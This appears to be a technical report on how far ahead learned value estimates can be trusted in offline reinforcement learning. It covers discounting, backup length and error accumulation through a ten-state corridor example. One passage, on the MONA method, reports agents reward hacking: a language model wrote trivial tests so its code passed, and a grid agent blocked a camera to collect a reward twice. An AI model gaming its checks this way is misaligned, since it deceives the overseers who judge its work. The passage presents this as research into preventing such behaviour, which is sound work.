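# How Far Ahead to Trust a Learned Value Estimate: Horizon Length, Distribution Shift and Short-Sighted Decisions

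## Value estimates, logged data and the different meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In many methods, the agent estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total reward it predicts will follow, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers have applied such methods to video games, robot arms and dialogue systems. They would also like to apply them to medical treatment, where trial and error on patients is unacceptable.

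A value estimate predicts future rewards, and someone has to choose how far ahead it looks. An agent that counts only near-term rewards will pass up actions whose benefits come late, but one that also counts distant rewards has to rely on predictions about states it has not reached, any of which may be wrong. The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot test its predictions by acting. Researchers use "horizon" for at least five different quantities, so two papers on shortening the horizon can describe quite different changes to an algorithm.

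### The decision problem, and a corridor

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for the probability of each next state and for rewards. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. "Markov" means that states must be defined so that the current state and action fix the probabilities of everything that comes next, regardless of earlier history. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action in every state. The random policy picks every available action with equal probability. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state.

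This report uses one small example from here on. An agent starts at state s0, at the mouth of a corridor. It can exit, which ends the episode (one complete run of the task) with a reward of 1, or wait, which gives no reward and leads to s1. At each state from s1 to s9, it can move to the next state or leave, which ends the episode with no reward. Moving gives no reward until the agent reaches s10, where it receives R and the episode ends. R is 3 in the good corridor and 0.5 in the bad corridor, and neither corridor has any randomness. The corridors differ only in R, so at s0 an agent can tell them apart only from records of runs that reached s10.

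To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole run of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it comes. It also keeps an endless sum finite, because if no single reward exceeds some maximum, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ. When chance affects the outcome, the agent aims for the highest average return.

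The evaluation discount is the discount factor used for the final judgement of a policy. For the corridor, we set it to 0.99. Exiting at once is then worth exactly 1. Waiting and walking to the end takes ten actions, and R arrives with the tenth, weighted by 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The walk is worth about 2.74 in the good corridor and about 0.46 in the bad one, so the right choice is to wait in the good corridor and exit in the bad one.

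### Value estimates and the one-step backup

The Q-value of an action, written Qπ(s, a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The value therefore depends on what π does after the first action. A policy that waits at s0 and always leaves at s1 collects 0 in either corridor, so under that policy the Q-value of waiting is 0 even when R is 3. The optimal Q-value, Q∗(s, a), assumes the best possible behaviour after the first action. In the corridor, Q∗ of waiting is the 2.74 or 0.46 worked out above.

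A learning agent does not have these numbers. It has value estimates, which are learned predictions of them, and it acts greedily by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. Greedy choice depends only on the order of the estimates, so an estimate can be badly wrong without changing what the agent does. Suppose the agent's estimate for exiting is exact. In the good corridor, its estimate for waiting could be 1.7 too low and it would still wait. In the bad corridor, overestimating the value of waiting by more than 0.54 would send it down the corridor when it should exit.

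There are two basic ways to obtain an estimate. One can average the returns of complete runs, a procedure known as Monte Carlo estimation. Or one can update an estimate from another estimate, and most of this subject turns on that second way. After observing a single step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′.

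This is the one-step backup, also called bootstrapping or temporal-difference (TD) learning. Its target combines one observed reward with one prediction. Taking the maximum over next actions assumes that the agent will act greedily once it reaches s′. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the rule from the Bellman optimality equation, a consistency condition in which each optimal Q-value equals the expected reward plus γ times the best optimal Q-value in the next state. Replacing the maximum with an average over the actions that a policy π would take gives an estimate of Qπ instead of Q∗.

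Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0 and the records contain every possible step. The first pass over the records sets the estimate for going on at s9 to R and leaves the estimates for waiting and for going on at s1 to s8 at 0. The second pass sets the estimate for going on at s8 to 0.99R. Each later pass reaches one state further back, and the tenth sets the estimate for waiting at s0 to 0.99⁹R, which is correct. That estimate depends on nine others, one for each state from s1 to s9. With few records, or with a neural network in place of a table, each of the nine is an approximation, and each backup passes on the error in the estimate it uses.

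Algorithms of this kind differ mostly in how often they recompute the targets. Fitted Q-iteration holds the targets fixed until the estimates have converged to them, then computes new ones. The original Q-learning algorithm makes a small adjustment to its estimates after each observed step. Deep Q-networks, which store the estimates in a neural network, fall in between. They make many small adjustments towards targets computed from an older copy of the network.

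### Learning from somebody else's records

In the classic setting, the agent gathers its own experience and so tends to correct wrong estimates. If it overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than predicted and lowers the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning doesn't allow this correction, because the algorithm has to produce the best policy it can from a fixed dataset, without further interaction. Each step in the dataset consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. It may be unknown, and it may be a person or a mixture of many people.

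Levine and colleagues give examples of where learning from logged data alone would be useful. Hospital records contain patients' symptoms and the treatments physicians chose, and clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat patients, let alone a half-trained one. Companies have logs of conversations between customers and human staff. A robot learning a new skill could reuse all its past experience, so having cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers might be enough for it to cook one with onions and carrots. Older papers call this setting "batch reinforcement learning". "Off-policy" is a broader term for any method that can learn from a different policy's actions, including methods that keep collecting data.

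*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formal statement in which the actions in the dataset follow the behaviour policy's probabilities and the states follow the distribution that results from running that policy. Distribution shift is the difference between those states and actions and the ones the learned policy would meet or choose. Some of it is unavoidable, because a policy that never departs from the behaviour policy cannot improve on it.

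Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a good policy would visit. If every logged run in the corridor left at s4 or earlier, the log has no step beyond s4 and so no information about R. In 2020 Levine and colleagues considered it an open problem to formally define sufficient coverage. Theorists have since worked with coverage coefficients. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses one that reduces, when the estimates form a simple table, to the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes a given action in a given state to how often that pair occurs in the data. In the good corridor the best policy visits ten state-action pairs, each in a tenth of its steps. If going on at s9 makes up one in a thousand logged steps, the ratio for that pair is 0.1 divided by 0.001, which is 100. If the pair never occurs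 in the log, the ratio is infinite.

A table of estimates has no data for a missing state-action pair, but a neural network returns a number for every pair, and that number doesn't show whether the pair ever occurred in the data. Many offline methods therefore use pessimism, meaning they deliberately lower the value estimates where the data give little support.

### Five quantities called horizon

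*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "horizon reduction" for simulated runs cut short, value targets that span only a few steps, sequence models with a limited window, and hierarchical methods that optimise fixed-length segments of a run. These change different parts of a learning system. The five quantities below are worth distinguishing because lowering one can leave the others unchanged.

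The length of the task and the evaluation discount are both part of the problem itself. Some tasks end after a set number of steps. The benchmark tasks in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) run for between 10 and 200 steps, with no discounting. Other tasks continue indefinitely, and the evaluation discount takes the place of a time limit. In both cases, this horizon determines which rewards count towards the score, and how much. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats it as something the agent cannot change. If a system's designers care about results a year from now, an algorithm that excels over one month has not solved their problem.

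The guidance discount is the discount factor γ used inside the learning or planning procedure. Jiang and colleagues distinguish it from the evaluation discount, and Hu and colleagues apply the distinction to offline learning. The algorithm's designer chooses the guidance discount and can set it lower than the evaluation discount. Researchers usually translate it into a number of steps, the discount horizon 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 100 for a discount of 0.99. This number is the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step forever.

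Rewards beyond the discount horizon still count. With a discount of 0.9, the horizon is ten steps, but a reward ten steps away still has a weight of about 0.35, and roughly a third of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step. Tree-search programs nevertheless often treat the horizon as a cut-off when they need to turn a discount into a depth. The guidance discount limits how late a reward can come and still affect a choice. When it is too low, the result is a short-sighted, or myopic, decision, which is best over the horizon used but worse under the evaluation discount.

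Backup length is the number of real logged steps that go into a target before another estimate takes over. Papers write it as n. The one-step backup has n = 1. With a longer backup the target becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · max Q(sₙ, a′),

where the rewards come from n consecutive steps of one logged run and sₙ is the state at the end of them. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) has this description of the idea: a longer stretch of observed rewards before the switch back to an estimate. In the corridor with n = 5, the target for waiting uses the estimate at s5, and the target for going on at s5 already contains R. The estimate for waiting then rests on one other estimate instead of nine.

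Backup length therefore limits how many estimates are chained between a decision and the reward it leads to. However, the rewards in the sum come from the behaviour policy's actions, so a logged run that left at s3 contributes a 0 that is little evidence of how far a better agent would have got. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) call the length of this chain the "value horizon" and distinguish it from the "policy horizon", which concerns how complicated a mapping from states to actions the agent has to learn. Their test task for the value horizon, combination-lock, is similar to the corridor but longer. It has a line of states with two actions each; the correct action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Their comparison fixes the backup length n in advance. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via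 Value Stitching*, Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) let the algorithm choose n as it learns, and they mostly use "horizon" to mean n.

Lookahead depth is the number of steps an agent searches or simulates before it relies on a value estimate. An agent with a simulator can try out sequences of actions and compare the outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues study a procedure that tries every sequence of k actions, then estimates the value of each endpoint by playing on at random. The number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power k, so computation soon limits how far ahead the procedure can search. With 18 actions, the most that any of their benchmark tasks allows, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps. The corridor has only eleven possible runs, because leaving ends the episode.

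Lookahead search and longer backups both delay the use of a value estimate, but they differ in which actions they evaluate. A backup adds up the rewards for what the behaviour policy did, while a search compares actions that may not appear in the log. Search depth limits how far ahead the agent can try out actions before it relies on an estimate. An offline learner usually has no simulator and must fit a model of the environment to the same log, so its search is only as good as that model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) introduces models that sample the state n steps ahead, for any n, without generating the states in between, and there the horizon is n.

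The fifth quantity is the number of rounds of policy improvement. In each round, the algorithm estimates the values of the current policy, then forms a new policy that acts greedily on those estimates. Repeating these rounds is called policy iteration. Levine and colleagues note that with a table of values and no approximation, policy iteration steadily improves the policy until it is optimal. The number of rounds limits how far the final policy can move from the behaviour policy.

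After one round, the estimate for waiting in the corridor is the value of waiting once and then doing whatever the behaviour policy did at s1 to s9. If that policy often left early, the estimate will be low, even if R is 3 and the agent would have walked on. Later rounds count the agent's better behaviour further along, which the log supports less directly. Q-learning has no separate count of rounds, since the maximum in each backup is already a small improvement. In offline papers, "one-step RL" means a single round of improvement, not a one-step backup, and a method can have either without the other.

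The table takes the phrase "a horizon of ten" and applies it to the corridor under each of the five meanings.

| Quantity | Other names in use | What "ten" means in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | task horizon, evaluation horizon | The longest run has ten actions |
| Discount horizon | planning horizon, effective planning horizon | The guidance discount is 0.9 |
| Backup length | value horizon, TD horizon, horizon length | The target for waiting sums the ten rewards of a full logged run, with no estimate in it |
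| Lookahead depth | search depth, rollout length | A search from s0 gets as far as s10 and collects R |
| Rounds of policy improvement | policy-iteration steps | The algorithm evaluates a policy and acts greedily on the result ten times over |

Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" for a measure of how difficult a task is. It is roughly how deep an exhaustive search must go to find the best next action when random play is used to evaluate the endpoints. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the measure to tasks with an element of chance. The effective horizon is a property of the task, so it can't be set the way a guidance discount can, although its name is almost the same as the "effective planning horizon" in the title of the paper by Jiang and colleagues.

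The other term is "trust horizon", from *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024). For tasks with several states, it is the smallest number of steps over which the random policy's expected return ranks the best action first. For bandit problems, which have a single state and a set of options with unknown payoffs, Chen and Paternain use the term to count trials instead of steps, defining it as the smallest number of times the agent has tried each option.

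### The question

Suppose an agent at s0 estimates from logged data that waiting is worth 1.4. Exiting gives a reward of 1, so the agent, acting greedily, waits. This is the right decision in the good corridor, where the estimate is 1.3 too low, and a mistake in the bad corridor, where it is 0.9 too high. The agent cannot see which corridor it is in, and its estimate may be derived from nine other estimates, some of them for states that rarely appear in the log.

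The agent's designer could respond by shortening one of the horizons. A lower guidance discount gives less weight to everything far down the corridor, including both errors and real rewards. Doing only one round of policy improvement ties the estimate to what the behaviour policy did. Longer backups and deeper lookahead instead extend a horizon, because they use observed or simulated rewards for more steps before relying on an estimate. Each change affects both corridors, and a setting that protects the agent in the bad one may make it miss the reward of 3 in the good one. The designer therefore has to decide, for each kind of horizon, how far ahead the agent should trust its estimate for "wait".

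## Short-sighted decisions: what a horizon that is too short does

Every value estimate in this section is exact. The agent knows both corridors and which one it is in, so if it chooses worse than it could have, the horizon must be the cause. Real agents never have exact estimates, and a shorter horizon can help them when the estimates are wrong, but that benefit is easier to judge once the harm from a short horizon is clear.

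Q∗γ(s, a) is the optimal Q-value of action a in state s under a discount factor γ. An agent makes a short-sighted decision in state s when it picks the action with the highest Q∗γ under its guidance discount, but another action has a higher optimal Q-value under the evaluation discount, γeval. Jiang and colleagues evaluate a whole policy by its planning loss, which is the largest gap in any state between the value of the best policy under γeval and the value of the policy the agent follows. Both values are computed with γeval.

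In the good corridor, exiting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 3γ⁹, so the two are equal when γ is the ninth root of 1/3, about 0.885. An agent with a guidance discount of 0.9 values waiting at 1.16, so it waits. An agent with a guidance discount of 0.88 values waiting at 0.95, so it exits and collects 1 when it could have had 2.74. In the bad corridor, waiting is worth 0.5γ⁹, which is below 1 for every γ, so even an agent that counts only the next reward correctly exits.

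The threshold depends on the size of the late reward as well as the delay. If R were 10, the agent would wait at any discount above about 0.774. Whether exiting is a mistake also depends on the evaluation discount. If the walk took 120 actions, waiting would be worth only about 0.91 under γeval = 0.99, so exiting would be correct.

Other horizons have different effects. A depth-nine search from s0 that counts only the rewards it reaches selects exit, however large R is. Backup length has no such effect when estimates are exact, since one-step and ten-step backups both give waiting a value of 2.74. An algorithm can therefore use a single real step per update without being short-sighted, if the estimate at the end of that step is good.

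### The most a lower discount can cost

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and some maximum, Rmax. Take any policy and value it twice, once with γeval and once with a lower guidance discount γ. A reward that arrives after t steps has weight γeval^t in one total and γ^t in the other. If every reward were as large as possible, the two totals would differ by

B = Rmax · (1/(1−γeval) − 1/(1−γ)) = Rmax · (γeval−γ) / ((1−γeval)(1−γ)),

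so no policy's value changes by more than B between the two discounts.

The agent's policy is at most B worse than the policy that is best under γeval. This follows in three steps. Switching from γeval to γ lowers the value of that best policy by at most B. Under γ, the agent's policy is at least as good, because the agent chose the best policy under γ. Switching back to γeval cannot lower the value of the agent's policy, because no reward is negative. Jiang and colleagues use B as one part of a longer bound, whose other part covers errors in the agent's model of the environment.

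B is the difference between the two discount horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. With γeval = 0.99, γ = 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, B is 100 − 20 = 80. Although the highest possible total is only 100, the loss in some problems can come close to B. Suppose an agent makes a one-time choice between two contracts. The early contract pays 1 per step for fourteen steps and then nothing, while the late contract pays nothing for fourteen steps and then 1 per step forever. With a discount of 0.95, the early contract is worth 10.2 and the late one 9.8, so the agent chooses the early one. With a discount of 0.99, they are worth 13.1 and 86.9, so that choice loses about 74.

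The largest reward in the good corridor is 3, so B allows a loss of 270 with a guidance discount of 0.9, but the actual loss is zero.

### Why real losses are usually smaller

Signing the early contract is so costly because one action settles where the agent goes from then on, and the places it could go differ enormously in value. In 2016 Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, turned observations of this kind into bounds for planners with an accurate model. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate two of their measures:

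- Action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action affects the next state. For two actions in the same state, add up the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities; δ is the largest such total anywhere in the problem. It is 0 if actions never affect where the agent goes, and 2 if some pair of actions never leads to the same state.
- Value-function variation, κ, is the gap between the most and least valuable states when the agent behaves optimally under the guidance discount.

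The loss from planning with γ is then at most

(δ/2) · κ · (γeval−γ) / ((1−γeval) · (1 − γeval(1−δ/2))).

If δ is 2 and κ takes its largest possible value, Rmax/(1−γ), this expression equals B. With δ = 0.2, κ = 1 and the same discounts of 0.99 and 0.95, it falls from 80 to about 3.7. If δ is 0, the expression is also 0, and an agent that looks one step ahead does as well as any other. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose recommendations don't affect the outcomes of later ones.

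A single decisive state can raise δ to 2, as the one at the mouth of the corridor does. With a guidance discount of 0.88, the improved bound there is 33, compared with 275 for B and an actual loss of 1.74. Lefebvre and Durand tighten the improved bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. At a guidance discount of 0.9, the two policies agree throughout the good corridor, so their bound is correctly zero. Computing these quantities requires the true model, so they are more useful for thinking about a problem than for setting a discount.

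The formulas change smoothly with γ, but the loss changes in jumps. At the mouth of the good corridor, it is 1.74 for any guidance discount below 0.885 and zero from there up to 0.99. The Blackwell discount is the level above which the best policy stops changing. It is named after the statistician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite problem has a policy that remains optimal for all discounts close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) shows that there is also a level above which every optimal policy has this property. For any fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or cross finitely often, and a finite problem has finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last crossing below 1, after which the set of optimal policies stays the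 same.

Using a guidance discount lower than the evaluation discount does not make the policy worse as long as both lie above the Blackwell discount. The Blackwell discount is 0.885 in the good corridor and 0 in the bad one, where exiting is always best. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) conclude in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP* that some problems involve no real trade-off over time, and that in these a low discount produces optimal behaviour even if the designers care about the long term.

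Guarantees that hold for every problem are far weaker. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for an upper limit on the Blackwell discount, based on the number of states and the size of the numbers in the problem. For the good corridor, the limit is 1 minus roughly 10⁻¹⁹⁴. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens such limits by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, but any limit that holds for every problem must still cover the worst cases. The paper reviews constructed problems with n states and random transitions where the discount horizon at the Blackwell level is of the order of 2^(n/3), about a million steps for 60 states.

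A Blackwell discount close to 1 does not always mean a large loss, though. If R in the good corridor were 1.1, the choice would change at a discount of about 0.989, just below the evaluation discount. An agent that exited would lose about 0.005.

Lefebvre and Durand's study of partial observability suggests another reason why losses may be small in practice. An agent that sees only a noisy or incomplete signal has to treat several states alike, and averaging over them shrinks the differences that make planning ahead valuable. They prove that action variation never rises under partial observability. Value-function variation also tends to shrink, but their bound on it is loose and has an error term that can be large at high discounts.

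To test the idea, they generated 10,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one observations. The Blackwell discount tended to fall with the number of observations. With only one observation, looking a single step ahead was already optimal. These comparisons are with the best policy available to an agent with the same observations. Having fewer observations makes a long horizon less useful without improving the agent's decisions.

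They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the highest discount they tried, 0.98, did best. With moderate sensor noise some lower discounts did better, and with heavy noise no discount worked. Because those agents learned their estimates from experience, some of the gain from lower discounts probably came from reduced estimation error.

### A longer horizon can be worse than a very short one

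In the corridor, the agent exits on one side of a single threshold and waits on the other. But raising the guidance discount does not always bring the agent closer to the right choice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with two branches. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of 50γ − 50γ².

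The two branches have equal value at γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. Below the lower value, the agent goes left because it gives the 50 too little weight. Between the two values, it goes right because it gives the 50 enough weight but the later loss too little. Above the higher value, it gives the loss enough weight to go left again. Under γeval = 0.99 the right branch is worth about 0.5, so an agent with a discount of 0.5, which goes right, loses about 9.5, while an agent with a discount of 0, which goes left, loses nothing.

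As the discount changes, the preference between two fixed sequences of rewards can flip at most as many times as their step-by-step difference changes sign, by Descartes' rule of signs. In the good corridor, waiting minus exiting runs −1, then zeros, then +3, which allows one flip. In the fork, right minus left runs −10, +50, −50, which allows two. There is no general limit on the number of flips. Grand-Clément and Petrik showed this in 2023 with a chain much like the corridor but with rewards along the way, which can be chosen to make the best action switch at any list of discounts. A designer who gets the same policy from discounts of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore cannot be sure that 0.7 would give it too.

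Samiei and colleagues also measured which discount horizons work best on larger tasks, where agents learn by trial and error in a grid of cells. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the agent had to gather 40 rewards grouped in two tight clusters, and about 32 when the clusters were spread out. It was about 128 in a task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit. Short-sightedness can explain the poor results at short horizons but not the decline at very long ones, because with exact value estimates the longest horizon would earn at least as much total reward as any shorter one.

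### Cutting the record short, by accident and on purpose

A guidance discount gradually reduces the weight of late rewards. Some methods instead divide logged runs into segments of a fixed length H and learn from those. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from January 2026, gives three small deterministic problems in which such a learner is not guaranteed to find the better policy, even with unlimited data. The conclusions hold for the learners the paper describes. How far they apply to other methods depends on what information the paper's learners lack.

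In the problem called prefix-indistinguishable commitment, the agent first chooses L or R. Either choice leads into a chain of states with no further decisions, and at the end the agent receives a reward of 1 if it chose L and 0 if it chose R. For this to be a Markov decision process, the states in the chain must record the initial choice, but the learner cannot see that record. It also trains only on segments that begin after the choice and end before the reward. These segments all look the same, so the learner cannot tell L from R.

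This learner has seen neither the decision nor its result, and no choice of horizon could make up for that. If it had every recorded step and could see the mark, one-step backups would carry the 1 back along the chain to L, just as they carry R back along the corridor. The hidden mark is the more damaging of the two restrictions. Even if the program also drew segments starting at the initial choice, they would be too short to reach the reward, and without the mark nothing would connect them to the segments that do. The example is a good reason not to crop runs and discard the context, but it is not evidence against short backups.

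The problem about short-segment optimality is a real case of short-sightedness. At each step the agent can take a greedy action worth 1 or a patient action worth 0, and a single greedy action triggers a large penalty at the end. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the learner counts only the rewards of the first eleven steps. Being greedy throughout then scores 11 by the learner's count but −89 in fact, while being patient throughout scores 0 on both. The loss grows without limit as the penalty increases.

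This result depends on the learner putting no value on the state where it stops counting rewards. An n-step backup adds a value estimate there. If the state records that the agent has been greedy, an exact estimate is −100, and the greedy total is −89, as it should be. Many methods that train on short segments keep such an estimate, so the result does not apply to them, though they depend on how accurate the estimate is. The result does apply to a search that gives its endpoints a value of zero, like the nine-step search in the corridor.

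In the last problem, L and R lead into separate chains, so the true states show which action was taken. But the learner's features are identical for the two chains until the final states, and its segments again leave out both the choice and the ending. If the learner had complete runs but kept these features, backup length would matter. One-step backups would still fail, because values from both endings would flow into the same estimates. Summing the rewards over whole runs would succeed, because it links L directly to the 1 that follows.

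The paper's general condition, H-sufficiency, requires any two policies with different full returns to differ in at least one of the segment statistics the learner may use. When this condition fails, more data and larger networks cannot help. Whether it holds depends on the combination of task, dataset and features, so good results on one benchmark do not show that it holds on another.

Some designers limit the horizon on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do so to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want and may not notice. Their method trains the agent to choose each action for its immediate reward only, which is equivalent to a guidance discount of 0. An overseer adds to that reward a score for how useful the action is likely to be later, without seeing how things turn out.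 In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its code earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that it had not seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the unseen tests. In a simpler grid task, an agent could block a camera and collect the reward twice for pushing a block into a hole. The agent that optimised one step at a time did not do this, and the behaviour became more likely as the optimisation horizon grew. Unlike an agent with only a low discount, a MONA agent can still act with the future in mind, because the overseer's score reflects later usefulness. An overseer who knew the good corridor would approve of waiting, and the agent would wait. But the agent will not learn good plans that the overseer cannot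 recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

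## How estimation error grows with the horizon

An agent loses nothing by planning with the evaluation discount if its estimates are exact. But a learning agent's estimates contain errors, and each one-step backup copies part of the error in the estimate it uses.

Suppose the estimate for going on at s9 is too high by ε. Each backup multiplies the error by γ, so the estimate is too high by γε at s8, γ²ε at s7 and γ⁹ε at s0, the start of the corridor. A single error therefore shrinks as it moves back, but more slowly when the discount is higher. With ε = 0.1, the excess at s0 is about 0.04 under a discount of 0.9 and 0.09 under a discount of 0.99.

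Now suppose every backup adds an error of its own. The estimate at s9 is wrong by ε, the one at s8 by ε + γε, the one at s7 by ε + γε + γ²ε, and so on. After k backups the error is

ε(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = ε(1−γᵏ)/(1−γ),

which never exceeds ε/(1−γ). That ceiling is the error of one backup multiplied by the discount horizon: 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. Short chains stay well below it. Ten backups produce 6.5ε at 0.9 and 9.6ε at 0.99, and it takes a chain of a hundred to reach 63ε at 0.99.

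*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) derives the same sum for value iteration, which backs up every state in each pass. The formula has a second term for the error in the initial guess, and this term is multiplied by γ with each pass. A higher γ therefore lets new errors add up to a larger total and makes the initial error take longer to disappear. When γ is 0.99, up to 37% of the initial error can remain after a hundred passes.

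### Why the errors do not cancel

The sum above assumes that every error has the same sign. At a discount of 0.99, ten such errors of 0.1 add up to about 0.96. If they alternated between too high and too low, they would add up to less than 0.005. If they were independent and random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of the total error at s0 would be about 0.30.

Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its backup takes a maximum over estimated action values. Suppose a state has ten equally good actions whose estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest is too high by about 1.54 on average, because the maximum selects the action with the most positive error. With two actions, the average excess is about 0.56. The backup passes this excess to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it.

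The largest of several value estimates can be too high even without random noise. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that if m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero with an average squared error of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is a third, which occurs when nine estimates are a third too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Other errors give a larger excess, which typically grows with the number of actions.

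They also fitted polynomials to true values at a handful of states, so the training data contained no errors. The maximum over ten fits still exceeded the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every training point but was less accurate between them, which made the overestimates larger. More capacity alone therefore does not prevent overestimation when data are sparse.

The upward bias from taking the maximum depends on how close the actions are in value. If one action is much better than the rest, the maximum selects it regardless of the noise, and the error in its estimate can be positive or negative. In the corridor, leaving is worth 0 and the estimate for going on is usually well above that, so the maximum adds little bias. It would add about 0.1 per backup if each state, including s0, had ten equally good ways of going on, with independent errors of standard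 deviation 0.065.

Overestimating every value by the same amount would not change the agent's choices. But errors differ between states, and more of them accumulate in the estimate for an action whose reward is many backups away than in the estimate for an action rewarded immediately. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that deep Q-networks playing Atari games produced value estimates well above the returns the agents earned. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began.

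Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another, whereas the maximum uses one set for both. If the two sets have independent errors, an upward error that gets an action picked does not carry over into the target. When the actions differ in value, the target is then slightly too low on average, because the chosen action is sometimes not the best one. Double DQN uses an older copy of the same network as its second set, so the errors are not independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, report that overestimation persists for this reason. They trained two sets of estimates, each using the other's values in its targets, which reduced overestimation further and beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. All these agents could also correct overestimates by continuing to play, which an offline learner cannot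 do.

### The corridor with an error in every backup

Let each of the ten backups in the corridor add an error of +0.1, and let the estimate for exiting be exact. Waiting then looks worth

γ⁹R + 0.1 · (1−γ¹⁰)/(1−γ),

and the agent waits if this exceeds 1.

| Guidance discount | Accumulated error | Waiting, good corridor (R = 3) | Waiting, bad corridor (R = 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.51 | Wrongly exits in the good corridor |
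| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.85 | Right in both |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 3.70 | 1.41 | Wrongly waits in the bad corridor |

The agent chooses correctly in both corridors for any discount between about 0.822 and 0.930, which is a discount horizon of roughly 6 to 14 steps. The evaluation discount of 0.99 lies outside this range, so an agent that plans with it takes the bad corridor and gets a return of 0.46 instead of a possible 1.

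The lower end of the range is below 0.885, the threshold for an agent with exact estimates, only because the errors happen to inflate the value of waiting, which is the right choice in the good corridor. If every error were −0.1 instead, the agent would need a discount of about 0.944 or more to wait in the good corridor, and it would exit the bad one at any discount. The two ranges do not overlap, so a designer who knows the size of the errors but not their direction cannot find a discount that works in every case.

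Doubling the error to 0.2 per backup lowers the working range of discounts to between about 0.754 and 0.810. With errors below 0.057 per backup, the agent can use a discount of 0.99 and still choose correctly in both corridors. The best guidance discount therefore rises as the estimates improve.

Real learning systems can show the same two-sided pattern. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) trained agents to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with discounts from 0.9 to 1, and scored them on total undiscounted reward. Performance peaked at a discount of about 0.99. They attribute the decline at lower discounts to short-sightedness and the decline at higher discounts to unstable learning, which they blame on noise. The experiment covers only one task, and its agents gathered their own data. Tessler and Mannor note that the best discount depends on the environment and the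 algorithm.

### What the classical bounds guarantee

The classical bounds limit how much an agent can lose by acting greedily on estimates that contain errors.

Take estimates of how good each state is, all within ε of the optimal values, and an agent that scores an action by its reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Each score is wrong by at most γε. The agent may therefore prefer an action whose true score is up to 2γε below the best one, if the estimate flatters the worse action and undersells the better. It can make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted total of these losses is at most

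2γε/(1−γ).

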